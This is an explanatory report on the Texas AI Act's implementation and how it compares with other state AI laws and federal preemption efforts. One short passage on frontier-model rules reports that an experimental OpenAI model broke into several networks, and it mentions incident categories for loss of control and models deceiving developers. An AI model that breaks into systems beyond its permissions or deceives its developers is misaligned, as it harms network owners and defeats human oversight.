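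It is unclear whether the state budget covered any of these costs. The Legislative Budget Board's *Summary of Conference Committee Report for Senate Bill 1* (2025) lists $5 million for the attorney general's office that depended on the passage of "certain legislation", but the entry doesn't name the bills. Even if all of it was for the Act, it would pay for only a third of what the office said it needed. It is also unconfirmed whether DIR received any money for the private-sector sandbox.

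DIR's next budget request suggests that its plans for the sandbox are modest. GovTech's *DIR LAR Shows Shift From Cybersecurity Expansion to AI* reports that DIR asked for about $7.1 million for AI over the two fiscal years from September 2027. The money would cover AI governance and training for the public sector, help for agencies adopting AI tools, "AI sandbox programs" and staff support for advisory bodies. The budget board's 2025 estimates implied that DIR's work under HB 149 and SB 1964 would cost about $16 million in total over the same two years. The board expected SB 1964 alone to cost $7.3 million in its first two years, and subtracting the 3% that the state told agencies to cut from their base requests gives almost exactly $7.1 million. That could be a coincidence, but it is consistent with DIR having received money for SB 1964 and little or none for HB 149.

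None of this proves that a lack of money delayed the sandbox. GovTech's article does not mention a Section 9 certification, but a short news report could easily leave that out. The empty council may also be delaying the sandbox, because DIR must create the programme "in consultation with the council" and so far has nobody to consult. Lack of money is a weaker explanation for the empty council, because appointing people costs very little and the budget board assumed that existing resources could absorb the council's administrative costs. The Act sets no deadline for the appointments or the sandbox.

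### What DIR has delivered

DIR has made more progress on the parts of the Act that concern government. It published a standard notice called AI System Facts, which GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work* describes as a template for state agencies and local governments. They are supposed to post it wherever the public can use their AI systems and for systems that play a controlling role in important decisions. Sauerhoff said the notice satisfies the requirements of both the Act and SB 1964. Agencies do not have to send completed notices to DIR, so DIR cannot use them to check who is complying. A private clinic, which also has to disclose its use of AI, would need to adapt the template or write its own notice.

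The Act also requires DIR to collect information about how state agencies use AI or are considering using it, and it added AI systems to the inventory in a regular review of agencies' technology. In its 2026 review, DIR asked agencies which of their business applications use AI and what they do to reduce the risks. Every agency took part, and DIR expected to finish its report in the autumn. The Act may not be the only reason the review covered AI, because the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* amended the same section of the Government Code. Some of the review's questions were about "heightened scrutiny" systems, a category that appears in SB 1964 but not in the Act.

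This information could eventually affect the agencies. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission periodically reviews whether each state agency should continue to exist. The Act now requires it to consider how an agency uses AI and how it oversees AI use by the people and businesses it regulates. DIR would supply some of the evidence.

Much of DIR's other AI work falls under different laws. By August it had certified more than 100 AI training programmes for government employees under House Bill 3512, and its own free course had received over 60,000 views on YouTube. The Act also gives the council a training duty, so DIR is already doing much of the work the council would do if it met.

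### Who will appoint the council from January?

Governor Abbott, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick and House Speaker Dustin Burrows, all Republicans, can still fill the seven seats before the new officeholders take over in January 2027. Democrats won every statewide race in November, so the next governor and lieutenant governor will be Democrats. They also won the state House, which Fisher Phillips had expected Republicans to keep. House members elect the speaker when the new session opens, so the next speaker will probably be a Democrat too.

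If the seats are still empty then, Democrats will probably choose the whole council, and the new governor will pick its chair. If Republicans fill the seats first, their appointees could stay for years, because the Act gives the new officials no power to remove members early. Some of the first members would need shorter terms, since three or four terms must expire every two years, but the Act does not specify which members.

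## How does the Act compare with other states' AI laws, and could federal law displace it?

The Act covers more kinds of AI than most other state AI laws, but it requires less of private companies before anyone is harmed. Colorado's new law entitles people to an explanation when AI contributes to a decision to turn them down. Illinois holds employers liable for unintended discrimination by AI, and Utah requires businesses to disclose their use of AI to customers who ask. California and New York regulate the companies that build the most capable models. Congress could displace any of these laws, including the Act, but it does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026.

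| | Texas (the Act) | Colorado (SB 26-189) | Illinois (HB 3773) | Utah (AI Policy Act) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who develops or deploys AI in the state | Developers and deployers of AI used in important decisions | Employers | Businesses whose generative AI deals with consumers | Developers of frontier models, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Large developers of frontier models |
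| What triggers liability | Usually intent | Missing documents, notices, explanations or reviews | Discriminatory effect, or no notice | Failure to disclose | Failure to publish, report or follow a safety framework | Failure to report, or false statements |
| Duties before any harm | Disclosure by government and health care providers | Notice, documentation and records | Notice to workers | Disclosure, mostly on request | Published safety framework | Published safety framework |
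| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | Department of Human Rights, and workers through lawsuits | Division of Consumer Protection | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Cure period | 60 days | 60 days until 2030, with exceptions | None | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $200,000 per uncurable violation, or $40,000 a day | $20,000 per violation | Actual damages, with no fixed cap | $2,500 per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
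| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027, with enforcement paused | In force | In force | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 |

### Colorado's 2024 law and its replacement

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI systems, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024, and Capriglione's draft later that year resembled it. Both would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, intentional or not. Colorado's legislature later postponed its law's start to 30 June 2026.

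xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law on 9 April 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, it made six constitutional claims and argued that the law would force developers to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. The federal government joined xAI's side on 24 April. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the right to equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintentional disparate impact but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

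Three days later, a magistrate judge granted the parties' request to pause enforcement. xAI plans to move for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, may not investigate or sue over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that motion. The pause also covers any replacement law passed in the 2026 session. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the parties had cited the chance of a rewrite in their request.

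Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's rewritten AI law, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that the 2024 law had been "pretty aggressive". The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the mandatory risk management programmes, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*. Capriglione had cut much the same duties from his Texas bill 14 months earlier.

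Colorado still kept more requirements than Texas did. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must notify people before AI materially influences a decision about them in areas such as jobs, housing, loans or education. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the AI's role in plain language. The person can then correct wrong personal data and request human review, which the deployer must allow where "commercially reasonable". Many insurers and health care providers are exempt from most of these duties in their main business, but not when hiring. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

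Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state will probably be unable to enforce it for some time. Weiser must adopt rules by that date, and xAI then has 28 days to file its motion for an injunction. If the court refused the injunction on 1 April, for example, Colorado could act only on violations after 15 April. The docket showed no motion as of 16 November. xAI may also have fewer claims left to argue, since the National Law Review considers many of them moot now that the law has been rewritten.

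It is less clear which law has been in effect in Colorado since June. Lawyers generally say the 2024 law never took effect, but the signed text of SB 26-189 delays most of its provisions, apparently including the repeal, until 1 January 2027. Read literally, the text leaves the 2024 law in effect for six months. The question has little practical effect while the court order bars the attorney general from enforcing either law.

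Even after the pause ends, Colorado may enforce the law lightly. Weiser's office told businesses that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjust. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce objected that this promise is not binding. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), he asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser leaves office in January, and his successor could drop the policy. Texas, by contrast, wrote its intent standard into the Act.

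A second Colorado law, the Chatbot Safety Act, could cover careless chatbot companies that the Texas Act would probably miss. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the law will also take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require operators to create protocols for responding to suicide and self-harm, estimate users' ages and tell users that they are talking to AI. A company without a self-harm protocol would break the law even if it intended no harm.

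### A hiring tool that rejects older applicants

Suppose a company receives 200 job applications, half of them from people over 40, and uses an AI tool to choose whom to interview. The tool favours recent qualifications, which older applicants are less likely to have, so it picks 50 of the 100 younger applicants but only 25 of the 100 older ones. Nobody at the company or its software supplier wanted to exclude older applicants.

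The Texas attorney general would lose a case under the Act on these facts, because disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent under the statute.

A rejected applicant could still turn to older civil rights laws. The federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act allows some claims over unintended effects, known as disparate-impact claims, although an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Texas employment law follows the federal approach. But federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that outside applicants cannot bring these claims, and the appeals court that covers Texas does not appear to have settled the question. The applicant would probably need her own lawyer, because President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

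State law makes the most difference in Illinois, where the Chicago court's ruling prevents outside applicants from bringing the federal claim. House Bill 3773, which amended the Illinois Human Rights Act from 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, hiring and other employment decisions. It also bars them from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. An applicant could file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and later sue, without proving intent to discriminate. The clause refers to "employees", so an employer might argue that it doesn't protect applicants, but that reading would make little sense in a rule that covers recruitment.

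Illinois employers must also give notice that they use AI for these decisions. Without that notice, this employer would have broken the law even if the tool had treated every age group alike.

Colorado's 2024 law would have made the unequal results themselves a central issue, because the employer would have had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from them. The law that replaced it instead requires the employer to tell applicants about the tool and explain each rejection that the tool materially influenced. An applicant rejected on 5 January 2027 should have an explanation by 4 February. She could correct a wrong graduation date, but not the score the tool gave her. Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law would determine whether the rejection was discriminatory.

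If she won under that law, the court would divide the blame between the employer and the software supplier. If it awarded $100,000 and found the supplier 70% at fault for a tool the employer had used as intended, the supplier's share would be $70,000, and a contract clause making the employer pay it would be void. The Texas Act has no such rule, so the companies' contract would matter more in Texas.

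California will start regulating hiring tools under its privacy law on the same day as Colorado. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the California rules cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human judgment and the business meets one of the law's thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue. People can opt out of covered tools or appeal to a human, except for some hiring tools that work without unlawful discrimination. A California employer that has a trained person weigh every recommendation could fall outside these rules, but in Colorado it would still have to explain its rejections.

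### Disclosure and the sandbox in Utah

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in force since May 2024, is the closest of these laws to the Texas Act in that it regulates lightly. A business that uses generative AI with consumers must say so if a customer clearly asks. Licensed professionals must disclose it at the start of certain high-risk interactions, such as giving medical or financial advice. Texas has no equivalent rule for a shop's chatbot, although the state could use its consumer protection law against a business whose chatbot claimed to be human.

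Utah also runs a regulatory sandbox, which Texas has so far only put into law. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to relax rules for a company for 12 months and extend that once by another 12 months, while Texas's law allows 36 months or more. One agreement, announced in January 2026, allowed the health company Doctronic to use AI to renew some prescriptions.

### No special rules for the most capable models

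The Act applies the same rules to a spam filter as to the most powerful AI models. It does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report an accident.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks and give developers 72 hours to report.

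Texans benefit when a company publishes a framework for California, because the framework is public everywhere. But Texas officials have no matching right to receive incident reports. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into several networks this year, Texas joined other states in writing a letter about the incident.

SB 53 might not have required a report about that break-in either. It counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone is injured or killed, although a separate category covers models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. According to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order on 18 September that could lead to wider reporting of loss-of-control incidents and to outside checks on companies' safety frameworks.

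Illinois has also passed a safety law, which requires a yearly audit by an independent third party (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). Texas could add similar duties without changing the Act's intent standard, because a duty to publish or report applies whether or not anyone has caused harm.

### The Act overrides local rules

Federal law could pre-empt (override) the Act, and the Act itself pre-empts any local "ordinance, resolution, rule, or other regulation" on the use of AI. An Austin ordinance requiring landlords to disclose AI tenant screening would therefore have no effect. A zoning rule for data centres should still apply, because it regulates land and buildings, not the use of AI.

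The wording could also cover rules that the legislature probably did not want to abolish. A Texas school district is a political subdivision, so its ban on using chatbots in exams is arguably a local rule on the use of AI. A court would probably try to avoid that result, especially since another Texas law provides for local governments to manage their own use of AI. California's SB 53 also overrides local rules, but only those on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

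### Federal attempts to limit state AI laws

Governor Abbott anticipated federal limits on state AI law in his statement on signing the Act on 22 June 2025. Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on many such laws, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas was its leading advocate. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

President Trump tried another route in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, which Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes as a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially pre-empting state AI laws. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states, put some of their federal broadband money at risk, and directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws by 11 March 2026. Axios' *Justice Department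 joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that Colorado's was the only state law the order singled out.

The Act is an unlikely target for the task force. The federal case against Colorado challenged a duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact and an exemption for diversity efforts, and the Act contains neither. Colorado has now removed that duty, but in July *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that still cited the repealed Colorado law.

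A federal statute would threaten the Act more than the order does. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, which Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* treats as part of the same campaign. A House draft from June would bar some state AI laws for three years. Mills noted that there was still no federal AI law in October. If Congress doesn't pass one before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

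How much of the Act survived would depend on what Congress displaced. A ban on state rules about building AI models would affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act most. It might also remove the Texas Act's limits on developing AI systems but leave its limits on deploying them. The December order proposed that a federal law exempt state rules on child safety and on governments' own use of AI. Exceptions like these would preserve the Texas Act's rules on sexual content involving children, social scoring and disclosure by state agencies. If Congress also exempted general consumer protection laws, Texas could keep using the one it relies on most.

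The courts have not settled how far states can go in regulating AI. xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. In September a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. It is also challenging California's training-data disclosure law in a federal appeals court. That case could matter more for other states, because the disclosure duties in Colorado, Utah and Texas also compel speech.

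### A single national rule or many state laws?

Cruz supported the moratorium, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, objected specifically to Colorado's rules, writing that models "should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion policies). Crenshaw wants state rules to match existing compliance systems more closely and complains that Colorado has not estimated what its rules would cost businesses.

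The hiring example gives some support to the patchwork argument. A software supplier with customers in all three states needs to check for intent in Texas, test for unequal results in Illinois and prepare explanations in Colorado. But these duties do not conflict, and one product could meet all of them. The cost of compliance has to be measured, and Crenshaw complains that nobody has published the figures for Colorado.

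Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who led the effort to strip out the moratorium, argued that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children and online privacy. In October, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay pressed Colorado for stronger rules. In the California case, the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that transparency laws help people make informed decisions about products whose makers control most of the information.

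Blackburn's objection is hard to answer with a three-year ban alone, because the ban would remove even the short list of prohibitions that Texas kept, without replacing them. A national standard with its own duties could give Texans more protection than the Act does.
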